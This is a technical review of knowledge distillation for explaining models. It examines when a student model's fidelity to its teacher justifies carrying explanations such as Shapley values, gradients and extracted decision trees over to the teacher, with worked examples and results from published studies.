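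High agreement does not by itself show that a student learned from its teacher. On house numbers, the student agreed with its teacher 95.8% of the time, but a model that had learned nothing about the teacher agreed just as often. The smaller student on Tiny ImageNet also did no better than the controls. The Shakespeare students agreed with their teachers much less often, but learned far more from them.

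The two teachers in the same-architecture tests on Tiny ImageNet suggest why the results vary so much. The first teacher got 99.98% of its training images right, with a very low loss, so its outputs on them were almost the same as the true labels. A student learns little more from those outputs than from the labels. The second teacher trained on randomly altered images and got only 84% of its training images right. Its outputs therefore contained more information about its behaviour, and its student's disagreement with it fell by almost a third. An engineer who can't retrain the teacher can get a similar benefit by choosing inputs that the teacher has not memorised.

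The controls also matter for measures that compare probabilities. On ImageNet, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, fell from 0.260 for the model trained on labels to 0.106 for the student. Disagreement fell proportionally much less, from 26.4% to 23.5%. But a control with half its weight on equal probabilities reached a divergence of 0.099, so most of the improvement in divergence could come from the student becoming less confident in general, without learning which answers the teacher gave higher probabilities.

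Where students did learn from the teacher, most of the extra agreement was on inputs that the teacher got wrong. For the Shakespeare student with the same architecture as its teacher, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on the teacher's errors, compared with a little over 2 points on its correct answers. Part of this difference is probably because the controls already agree with the teacher on most of the inputs it gets right, which leaves less room for improvement there. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard the copying of errors as a safety concern, since distillation may pass on harmful mistakes. It is an advantage when the student is used to explain the teacher, because the explanation should cover the teacher's errors too.

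*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports the same pattern in particle physics. Its models estimate the probability that a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher for all 30 teacher-student pairs, by more than half on average. The teacher misclassified as background about half of the top-quark jets on which it was least confident. A student trained without the teacher did better on these jets, and distillation moved the student's outputs towards the teacher's mistakes. An average over all jets would not show this, so it makes sense to report fidelity separately for the teacher's correct and incorrect answers, and at different confidence levels.

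### Students that write text

Language models produce answers one token at a time, and a student can usually pick the same next token as its teacher but still produce a different answer. If a student picks the teacher's next token 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will reproduce only 37% of 100-token answers exactly. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) calls next-token comparison a local notion of fidelity and evaluates complete responses instead.

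Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared students' final answers with their teachers' in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled Qwen and Llama models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 89.1% of answers in one set of simple arithmetic problems and up to 94.5% in another. Some of this agreement occurs because both models are right, since an arithmetic problem has only one right answer.

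Ramesh and colleagues also compared the wording of the models' written reasoning using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. Students' wording overlapped more with their teachers' after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, but higher overlap was not associated with higher accuracy. Agreement on final answers was also not statistically significantly related to accuracy on four of the six arithmetic benchmarks, and on the other two, the more accurate students agreed with their teachers less.

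### The inputs behind a score

A fidelity score is an average over a particular set of inputs, and it can change a great deal with the set. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes this explicit by writing the input distribution μ into the measure:

$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[(g(X) - f(X))^2\bigr], \qquad \text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)}$$

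The reference *r* is a simple predictor that the student should beat. If *r* always predicts the teacher's average output on the test inputs, the skill equals R squared.

Burger tested this with local students similar to LIME's linear models. The teacher was a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Burger picked 50 points where the teacher's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each one, he drew 3,000 random points from a bell-shaped distribution, fitted a logistic regression to the teacher's outputs on them, and tested it on another 4,500 points.

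| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Skill was 0.74 overall but only 0.26 close to the point that the student was supposed to explain. The overall figure barely reflects this weakness because few test points are that close. Even if the students had been perfect within a distance of 0.3, the overall error would only have fallen from 0.054 to 0.049. The problem can get much worse with more input features. If the inputs had ten dimensions instead of two, with the same spread in each, only about one test point in 675 million would lie within 0.3 of the explained point.

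These cases were difficult because Burger chose points on the teacher's decision boundary, where its output is likely to change quickly, and weighted all 3,000 training points equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to nearby ones. Fidelity would probably be better around inputs that the teacher classifies confidently. But the decisions people ask about are often borderline, so it is worth measuring fidelity close to the explained input as well as across its neighbourhood.

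How closely a student matches its teacher also depends on the inputs used to train it. In another experiment, Burger fitted LIME's linear models to a random forest that classified people in census data, and tested them on real records similar to the one being explained. The mean squared error was 0.017 when the training data was LIME's own random samples, and 0.006 when it was samples drawn from similar real records. The two sampling methods differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Artificial samples can also be impossible in real life. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features of the census records, 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses, and a student can match its teacher on such records without matching it on real ones.

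### Outside the familiar distribution

Explanation methods often query models on unusual inputs, such as reviews with half the words missing. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied how closely a copy matches the original model on unfamiliar inputs. They made each copy by simplifying one attention layer of a language model and leaving the rest unchanged, rather than by training a student. Attention layers determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

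Friedman and colleagues first studied models that learned to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They simplified these models by compressing the vectors that control attention in the second layer to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

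On deeply nested brackets, a version with eight dimensions failed on some at depths 11 and 12 that the original closed correctly. Another version, in which each token drew on only one earlier token, was slightly more accurate than the original on deep nesting. Studying the first version would therefore lead someone to underestimate how well the original handles deep nesting, and studying the second would lead them to overestimate it.

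Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched the original models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention component left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. The researchers found no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

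One explanation from Friedman and colleagues is that compression keeps the features that vary most on familiar inputs, and may lose others that are essential on unfamiliar ones. Something similar could easily happen to a trained student, since ignoring a feature that rarely affects the teacher's output barely raises the student's training error. These simplified models also shared most of the original's weights, an advantage that a student lacks. High fidelity on ordinary reviews is therefore weak evidence that a student will match its teacher on masked reviews.

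### A good copy can be a poor predictor

Fidelity measures how well a student matches its teacher, rather than how well it predicts real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) examines this difference using linear students. He defines a network's linearity score as the R squared between the network's outputs and those of the linear model that best fits them. A score near 1 means a linear student can copy the network almost perfectly.

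On data about medical insurance costs, the network's linearity score was 0.92, meaning the linear student copied it closely. Eshbaugh then compared three models' predictions with the true costs. The network had an R squared of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained on the true costs had 0.78, and the linear student had only 0.67.

The linear student predictably scored below ordinary linear regression, which finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If all the scores came from the same inputs and both linear models were the best possible fits, about 85% of the network's squared error would be a linear function of the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's R squared from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems implausibly high for insurance costs. Differences in how the models were fitted or scored probably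 account for some of the student's low result.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. The linear student's fidelity was about 0.65 both in these areas and in the richest 10%. Yet the student predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle areas (a typical error of 0.72 versus 0.52) and more accurately in the richest (0.84 versus 0.93). In the poorest 10% of areas, fidelity fell to 0.29.

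One can still use a student to explain its teacher, but it would be a mistake to read the student's weights as evidence about what drives insurance costs. Eshbaugh's ordinary linear model would be better for that purpose, since it is just as easy to read and predicts the true costs more accurately.

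## Why matching outputs need not mean matching explanations

Reporting a student's explanation as an explanation of the teacher relies on a short inference:

1. The student's outputs match the teacher's.
2. The explanation is true of the student.
3. Therefore, the explanation is true of the teacher.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that models with matching outputs have the same explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests of explanation methods rely on this assumption. They formulated it as the claim that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They set it out for others to debate and did not defend it.

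Two models can reach the same outputs by different reasoning, just as two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result. Matching outputs guarantee matching explanations only when the explanations describe nothing more than how outputs depend on inputs, and the two models give exactly the same output for every possible input. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that any method that removes parts of the input and compares the outputs will give two such models the same attributions. But a student matches its teacher only on some inputs, and only approximately, and either limitation means that their explanations can differ.

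### Two features that are always equal

Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same number, perhaps because someone recorded it twice. The teacher outputs the first column, so *f* = *x*₁, and the student outputs the second, so *g* = *x*₂. The models agree on every row, so no test on the data could tell them apart.

If features are removed by setting them to 0, then in a row where both columns are 1, removing *x*₁ lowers the teacher's output from 1 to 0, and removing *x*₂ changes nothing. The teacher's Shapley values are therefore 1 for the first column and 0 for the second, and the student's are 0 and 1. The difference comes from the masked copies (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data and on which the two models give opposite answers.

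Lin and colleagues tested a version of this with two logistic regressions on four features, the first two of which were identical. One model had the coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other had 0, 5, 3 and 1. The models' Shapley values could differ greatly when the experimenters replaced removed features with zeros or with values drawn without regard to the remaining features. The difference was close to zero when they used conditional removal, which draws values that are plausible given the remaining features.

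Conditional removal never creates the row (1, 0). If it keeps *x*₂ = 1, it also fills in *x*₁ = 1. If the average output over the whole table is 0, each column then gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. The student's explanation therefore holds for the teacher again, but it gives half the credit to a column that the teacher ignores.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a less extreme example. The teacher again outputs *x*₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *x*₂ has the same value as *x*₁ with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.9, a student that outputs *x*₂ agrees with the teacher on 90% of inputs. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are:

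| How removed features are filled in | Teacher: *x*₁, *x*₂ | Student: *x*₁, *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the other feature | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditionally on the other feature | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 |

Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features an explanation removes. Unconditional filling, which ignores the remaining features, shows how the output changes when someone sets a feature to another value, while conditional filling, which takes them into account, shows how the expected output changes when someone learns the feature's value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two can give very different scores when features are correlated, which they usually are. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious drawbacks in both: conditional filling requires a model of how the features are related,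 and unconditional filling queries the model on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between Shapley values that ignore correlations among features and conditional ones that account for them depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by the scores that ignore correlations. In another test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to correlated genes that a sparse model had left out.

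Chen and colleagues conclude that scores which ignore correlations are the better choice for most explanations, since the aim is usually to explain the model itself. This is a problem for anyone using a student model, because these scores can differ completely between two models that agree on all the data.

### Close outputs, different slopes

Many attribution methods for neural networks use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input feature changes. For these, even a close match on every possible input is not enough. Take any smooth teacher *f* with one input, and add a small, fast wave to it:

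$$g(x) = f(x) + e\,\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{e^2}\right), \qquad g'(x) = f'(x) + \frac{1}{e}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{e^2}\right)$$

Here *e* is a small positive number. The sine is never larger than 1, so the outputs never differ by more than *e*, but the slopes can differ by as much as 1/*e*. With *e* = 0.01, the outputs differ by at most 0.01 and the slopes by up to 100. If the teacher's slope is 2 everywhere, the student's swings between −98 and 102, completing a full cycle each time *x* increases by about 0.0006. Making *e* smaller brings the outputs closer together but increases the largest difference between the slopes.

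No training procedure would produce exactly this student, but ordinary training does little to prevent milder versions of the problem. Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks*, point out that distillation matches the two models' outputs at the training inputs but not their gradients. They fitted a polynomial of degree 15 to eight points on a teacher polynomial of degree 20. The student passed through all eight points but differed from the teacher between some of them. This is expected, because a polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients, so infinitely many pass through any eight points.

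One remedy is to train the student to match the teacher's gradients as well as its outputs, as in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017). Closed models don't provide these gradients, and Jafari and colleagues consider the method to require too much computation for networks with many inputs and outputs. They instead move training inputs in the direction in which the two models' outputs diverge fastest, query the teacher there, and retrain the student on the results. On handwritten digits, this raised the accuracy of a student 160 times smaller than its teacher from 88.0% to 91.5%. Because the teacher scored 98.1%, the 88.0% student can have agreed with it on at most 89.9% of the test digits, and the 91.5% student must have agreed on at least 89.6%. The 91.5% student was therefore almost certainly the better copy. But this method also needs the teacher's gradients to choose the new inputs.

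The student's response to a large change in input is a safer guide to the teacher than the student's slope. If each student output is within *e* of the teacher's, the change in the student's output between any two inputs differs from the change in the teacher's by at most 2*e*. With *e* = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.02, however much the student's slope varies between those inputs. Removing a word from a review is one such change.

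### What does transfer

Suppose that the student's output is within *e* of the teacher's on every masked copy of the input. Write δ(*S*) for the student's error when only the parts in *S* remain, so that δ(*S*) always lies between −*e* and *e*. The student's Shapley value for part *i* then differs from the teacher's by

$$\phi_i(g) - \phi_i(f) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(S)\,\bigl[\delta(S \cup \{i\}) - \delta(S)\bigr]$$

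where *w*(*S*) is the share of orderings from the Shapley formula. Each bracket contains two errors of at most *e*, so it is at most 2*e* in size. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the whole sum is a weighted average of the brackets and is also at most 2*e*. A leave-one-out score involves just one such bracket, in which *S* contains every part except *i*, so the same limit applies.

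Lin and colleagues prove that the limit holds for any attribution method that calculates scores as weighted sums of the outputs and keeps each part's score between the smallest and largest effects of adding that part. The Euclidean distance between the teacher's list of *d* scores and the student's is then at most 2√*d* times *e*.

The limit also guarantees that if the student's scores for two parts of the input are more than 2*e* apart, the teacher's scores put those parts in the same order. For both kinds of score, this holds because the difference between two parts' scores is off by at most 2*e*, even though each score can itself be off by 2*e*. With leave-one-out scores, the output on the complete input cancels out of the difference, leaving only two outputs.

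In practice the errors are usually smaller than the limit. The "not bad" student from the first section had a largest error of 0.45, on "bad" alone, so the limit is 0.9. Its Shapley values were off by only 0.1, but that was still enough to give "bad" the wrong sign. The limit guarantees the right sign for a score as small as the teacher's −0.05 only if *e* is below 0.025.

The largest error is hard to establish when an input has a million masked copies, but for Shapley values an average error is enough. The formula above implies that the error in part *i*'s score is at most twice the student's average absolute error on the copies that the formula uses. An engineer can sample these copies by drawing the other parts as suggested for training masks, with every set size equally likely, and including part *i* half of the time. If the average error on such copies is 0.01, the student's Shapley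 value is within 0.02 of the teacher's. The engineer has to estimate that average from a sample, but a few hundred teacher calls should usually give a reasonable estimate.

### Why a low error on ordinary data is not enough

A student's average error on ordinary reviews meets none of these conditions. A student with an average error of 0.001 over 1,000 reviews could still have an error of 1 on the review that someone wants explained. More importantly, the average does not measure the student's error on masked copies.

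Lin and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose the models' outputs are probabilities, which can never differ by more than 1, and that the student is within *e* of the teacher on realistic inputs. If a share *Q* of the filled-in copies is realistic, their argument limits the error in the value function to

$$e\,Q + (1 - Q)$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *Q* = 0.5, the limit is 0.505, which is too large to be useful. Conditional removal fills in only realistic values, which makes *Q* equal to 1, so closeness on realistic inputs is enough. The closeness must still hold for all the realistic inputs that the method queries, and the method requires a good estimate of which values are plausible. Lin and colleagues describe the procedures for estimating this as more complex and error-prone than the alternatives.

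They also suggest that accurate distillation should preserve attributions. This is right if "accurate" means that the student matches the teacher on the inputs the attribution method creates.

### The explanation gap

Sometimes an explanation describes a simpler function that nobody deliberately trained. SmoothGrad, a popular method for explaining image classifiers, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the model's gradients over the noisy copies. The result looks cleaner than the ordinary gradient. It is also the exact gradient of a different function, a blurred version of the model that averages the output over nearby images. SmoothGrad therefore explains the blurred model correctly, but its explanation may not fit the original model.

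Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the explanation gap between a model *f* and such an implied function *f̃* as

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int \bigl\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \bigr\rVert^2\,dx$$

This adds up the squared differences between the two functions' gradients over the inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues split the difference between the functions into waves. Each wave contributes to the gap in proportion to the square of its frequency, so small, rapid disagreements dominate. In the sine example with *e* = 0.01, the average squared difference is about 0.00005 for outputs and about 5,000 for slopes.

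The researchers could not measure the gap directly because the implied functions are usually inaccessible. As a proxy, they measured how much fine detail each explanation contained and how much each method changed that amount relative to the ordinary gradient. For a network with the standard ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, the ordinary gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286. The scores were 0.202 and 0.196 for a network with a smoother activation, which left SmoothGrad much less detail to remove.

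A small change in this measure does not prove that the gap is small, because two explanations can contain equal amounts of fine detail but highlight different parts of the image. A better test would compare a trained student's gradients directly with the teacher's on the inputs that need explaining, but this requires access to the teacher's gradients. The results for the smoother network suggest that a smooth student would do better with a smooth teacher, but the experiments did not involve trained students.

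### Several students that fit equally well

With the two equal columns, the student *g* = *x*₂ is one of infinitely many perfect copies. Any student of the form

$$g(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

matches the teacher on every row, whatever the number *a*. If zeros replace removed features, its Shapley values for the row (1, 1) are *a* and 1 − *a*. With *a* = 3, the first column gets 3 and the second gets −2. The data cannot say which of these students to use.

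Researchers who train models on real outcomes have the same problem. Vidal and Ferry describe the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable. These models can differ in structure, fairness and individual predictions. For students, error means mismatch with the teacher, so the set contains every student that copies the teacher almost as well as the best one does.

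A detail of training that has nothing to do with the teacher often determines which student is selected from the set. For example, engineers commonly add a penalty on large weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights selects *a* = 0.5, so the student gives both columns equal credit. A penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for every *a* between 0 and 1, so the fitting algorithm determines which value is chosen. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in models of gene data, where one common penalty leads a model to use a few features from each correlated group and another spreads credit across the group.

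Retraining the student several times can reveal the problem but can't rule it out. Burger distinguishes the student's fidelity from the explanation's stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when someone repeats or modifies the procedure. If equally good students give very different attributions, most of them must be wrong about the teacher. But students trained with the squared penalty would all make the same mistake of giving the two columns equal credit.

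One could also report the range of attributions across the whole set. Vidal and Ferry describe optimisation methods that find such ranges for some simple kinds of model without listing every model in the set. In the two-column example, the range is unlimited, but reporting it would at least be accurate.

A better reason to choose one student over another is that it matches the teacher on inputs missing from the data. The row (1, 0) has no real outcomes, but an engineer can query the teacher on it. The teacher outputs 1, and only the student with *a* = 1 does the same. The most useful inputs to query next are therefore those on which good students disagree most. Without such a reason, someone can train many equally faithful students and report whichever one makes the teacher look best.

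### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining one model with another. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a student disagrees with its teacher 10% of the time, a user who can't tell when the student is wrong can't trust either model. For decisions such as bail and parole, Rudin recommends models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

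Rudin thinks an even more important problem is that a student may use different features from its teacher. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary model, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS. This linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear. A linear student could therefore use race to approximate the non-linear effects of age and criminal history, even if COMPAS did not depend on race beyond those correlations. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

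A simpler explanation need not be wrong, because the same function can have both a complicated form and a simple one. For example, (*x* + 1)² − (*x* − 1)² equals 4*x* for every *x*. Similarly, Vidal and Ferry describe methods for replacing collections of decision trees with smaller models that make identical predictions on every input. Rudin's practical advice still holds, since anyone with a readable exact copy could use it instead of the original. Such a copy probably doesn't exist for a language model with billions of parameters.

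An explanation can also avoid error by claiming less. The statement "Removing 'not' lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.1" is far simpler than the sentiment model and completely true of it, because it describes only two inputs and leaves out the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that explanations lose information and that each method will fail on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, instead of asking whether it is faithful.

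However, the stated region must include every input the explanation relies on. Vidal and Ferry report recent methods that shrink a collection of trees further by guaranteeing identical predictions only on plausible inputs, or only on those where the original is also confident. These guarantees would not cover implausible masked copies such as (1, 0), so the smaller model could still give the wrong attributions.

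A third reply to Rudin is that users can measure the error. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) make this reply in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. They trained linear students to copy neural networks that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge notes. For one of these teachers, DR-CAML, the rank correlation between the student's and the teacher's outputs was 0.79, compared with 0.04 for a similar linear model trained on the true codes. The student did worse on other measures. Its F1 score, which combines missed codes and false alarms, was only 0.05 out of 1 when they turned both models' outputs into yes-or-no decisions and gave every code equal weight.

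DR-CAML also produces its own explanations by highlighting the passages it weights most heavily. For some notes, DR-CAML and the student highlighted nearly the same passage. But for a note coded for major depression, DR-CAML highlighted a passage mentioning a suicide attempt and depression, while the student highlighted one about an evaluation by psychiatrists. This doesn't prove that the student's explanation was wrong, since the passages a network weights most heavily may not determine its output.

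Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the teacher makes the same prediction as the student before using the student to explain an important prediction. This takes a single query and catches the 10% of cases in Rudin's example where the two models disagree. But the student that copies the wrong column passes this check on every row, so the explanation can also be wrong in the other 90% of cases, and Rudin's figure is too optimistic. Comparing the two models on masked copies of the input is a much stronger check. It limits the error in the Shapley values, and an engineer can also use the residuals on those copies to correct the values.

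## Students simple enough to read

A student small enough to read needs no attribution method, because its structure is the explanation. The student may be a decision tree, a linear model with one weight per input, an additive model with one curve per input, or a prototype model, which compares the input with a set of examples. Reading the student is enough to verify what it does, but not whether the teacher does the same.

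### Growing a tree with fresh queries

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 50, that lead to answers at the ends of the branches, called leaves. CART, the standard algorithm, chooses each question using only the training examples that reach that point in the tree, so later questions are based on fewer examples. If 404 patients spread evenly over a tree with 16 leaves, each of the last eight questions is based on about 50 of them. With hundreds of features to choose from, some feature will probably separate 50 patients well by chance.

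A teacher can label as many new inputs as the engineer wants. When too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, generates more inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that node and has the network label them before choosing a question. It works first on the node where fidelity can improve most, which is one that many inputs reach and where the tree often disagrees with the network. Its questions can also take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which makes the tree smaller but each question harder to read.

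Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, describe a later algorithm of this kind:

1. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs, as a source of new inputs.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. For each leaf, combine the conditions on its path. However long the path, they reduce to at most one lower and one upper limit per feature.
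4. Draw *n* new inputs within those limits and query the teacher on them.
5. Find the feature and threshold that best separate the teacher's answers.
6. Split the leaf with the most to gain, and repeat until the tree reaches a chosen size.

The gain in the last two steps is the fall in a quantity called Gini impurity. For the inputs that meet a set of conditions *C*, it is

$$H(C) = \Bigl(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Bigr)\,\Pr[C]$$

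Suppose that 10% of inputs reach a leaf and the teacher answers "yes" to half of them. The impurity is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. A question then splits these inputs into two equal groups, one with 90% "yes" and the other with 10%. Each group has an impurity of 0.009, so the gain is 0.05 − 0.018, or 0.032.

In step 4, the algorithm draws each feature from a bell curve cut off at the leaf's limits, so every draw lands in the leaf. An older method by Breiman and Shang draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs outside the leaf. If only one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, that method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 useful ones. But the newer algorithm treats the features as independent within each bell-shaped component, so it can generate patients who could not exist.

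Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 new inputs per estimate when imitating a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. A tree with 31 nodes has 15 questions, so it needs at least 15,000 calls to the teacher model. These calls cost almost nothing for a random forest, but would cost about 30 dollars at GPT-4o's rate of 0.2 cents a call.

The table gives the fidelity of the extracted trees on three medical tasks, as F1 scores with the teacher's answers taken as correct.

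| Task | Teacher | Tree with new queries | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The new queries helped on all twelve problems that Bastani and colleagues tried, though often only slightly. The type of teacher sometimes mattered more. When predicting school grades out of 20, the tree typically differed from a random forest teacher by 0.6 points and from a neural network teacher by 2.1.

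Bastani and colleagues also prove that with enough queries, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data. But that tree can be a bad copy of the teacher, because the procedure chooses one question at a time. Suppose the teacher answers "yes" when exactly one of two independent features is positive, and each is positive half the time. Splitting on either feature leaves the teacher's answers evenly divided on both sides, so no first question has any gain. The algorithm stops with a single leaf that is right half the time, although a tree with three questions would copy the teacher perfectly.

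Average agreement can also hide the mistakes that matter most. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter version of the work, extracted trees from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree built with new queries chose the same action as the controller in 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart themselves, the tree built with new queries earned an estimated reward of 190, compared with 200 for the controller and 36 for the CART tree. Either the CART tree's errors fell in states where a wrong move drops the pole, or its early errors led it into states it had never learned.

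### What the extracted trees revealed

A readable student can expose a fault that nobody thought to test for. Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included an invalid feature, the time until recurrence, which reveals the answer. They extracted a tree of only seven nodes from each of ten forests. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was the first feature tested in six.

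A feature's absence from the tree is much weaker evidence. In the data on school grades, gender appeared in seven of ten extracted trees, always below more important features such as grades in other classes. Bastani and colleagues then used the forests to estimate the average difference between predictions for male and female students. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.70 points where the tree included gender, and between 0.11 and 0.32 where it did not. So someone who didn't find gender in the tree might wrongly conclude that the forest ignored it.

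The trees also suggested where gender mattered. In five of the seven, the split on gender applied to students with low grades elsewhere. In the two trees with the largest effects, the subgroup accounted for about two thirds of the forest's overall dependence on gender. A single importance score for gender could not have identified these students. The best use of an extracted tree seems to be to suggest a hypothesis that the engineer then tests on the teacher model.

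Individual branches are less trustworthy because some of their tests change from run to run. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees for the diabetes task and compared them node by node. In an average pair of trees, 52% of the nodes used the same test when each estimate was based on 2,000 samples. With 20,000 samples, the figure rose to 67%.

### Trees that copy exactly

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes an algorithm for teachers that are random forests, in which many trees vote on the answer. It builds a single student tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every possible input, with either the least possible depth or the fewest possible leaves.

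An exact copy is possible because a forest compares features with a finite list of thresholds. These thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's answer is constant inside each box. With *h* thresholds for feature *j*, the number of boxes is

$$\prod_{j} (h_j + 1)$$

Eight features with five thresholds each give 6⁸ boxes, or about 1.7 million. The algorithm works on regions, which are larger boxes made of these small ones. If the forest gives one answer throughout a region *R*, a single leaf is enough and the required depth is zero. Otherwise the depth is

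$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits}} \bigl(1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\bigr)$$

The algorithm stores the result for each region and reuses it. It also skips thresholds that cannot lead to a shallower tree. If the left part already needs a tree at least as deep as the right part, moving the threshold further right only enlarges the left part, so its tree cannot become shallower. These shortcuts matter because the example has about 38 billion regions.

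Vidal and colleagues tested the method on small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Fewest leaves in an exact tree | Seconds to find it | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 1,381 | 36 |
| Criminal records (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 0.1 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 0.2 | 16 |
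| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 12 | 0.01 | 13 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 54 | 170 | 18 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 6 | 22 |

On three of the six data sets, the exact tree was smaller than the forest and took a fraction of a second to find. On the breast cancer data, it had almost 15 times as many leaves as the forest, too many to read as a whole. A person could still follow the path to a single decision, since the tree's depth was about 18.

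Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches a forest. In practice, computing time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees. Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that still guarantees an exact copy, but not the smallest one. Its trees had about 20% more leaves on average, and it ran in under a minute on a data set with 50 features. Neither version applies to neural networks, for which Vidal and colleagues consider exact copies generally unattainable.

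The pruned trees in the last column are not guaranteed to be exact. Vidal and colleagues started from the shallowest exact trees, which usually had more leaves than the smallest exact trees, and removed every question that had no training examples on one side. On the breast cancer data, pruning removed 98% of the leaves. Accuracy on test patients fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned tree must have disagreed with the forest on at least 0.7% of them.

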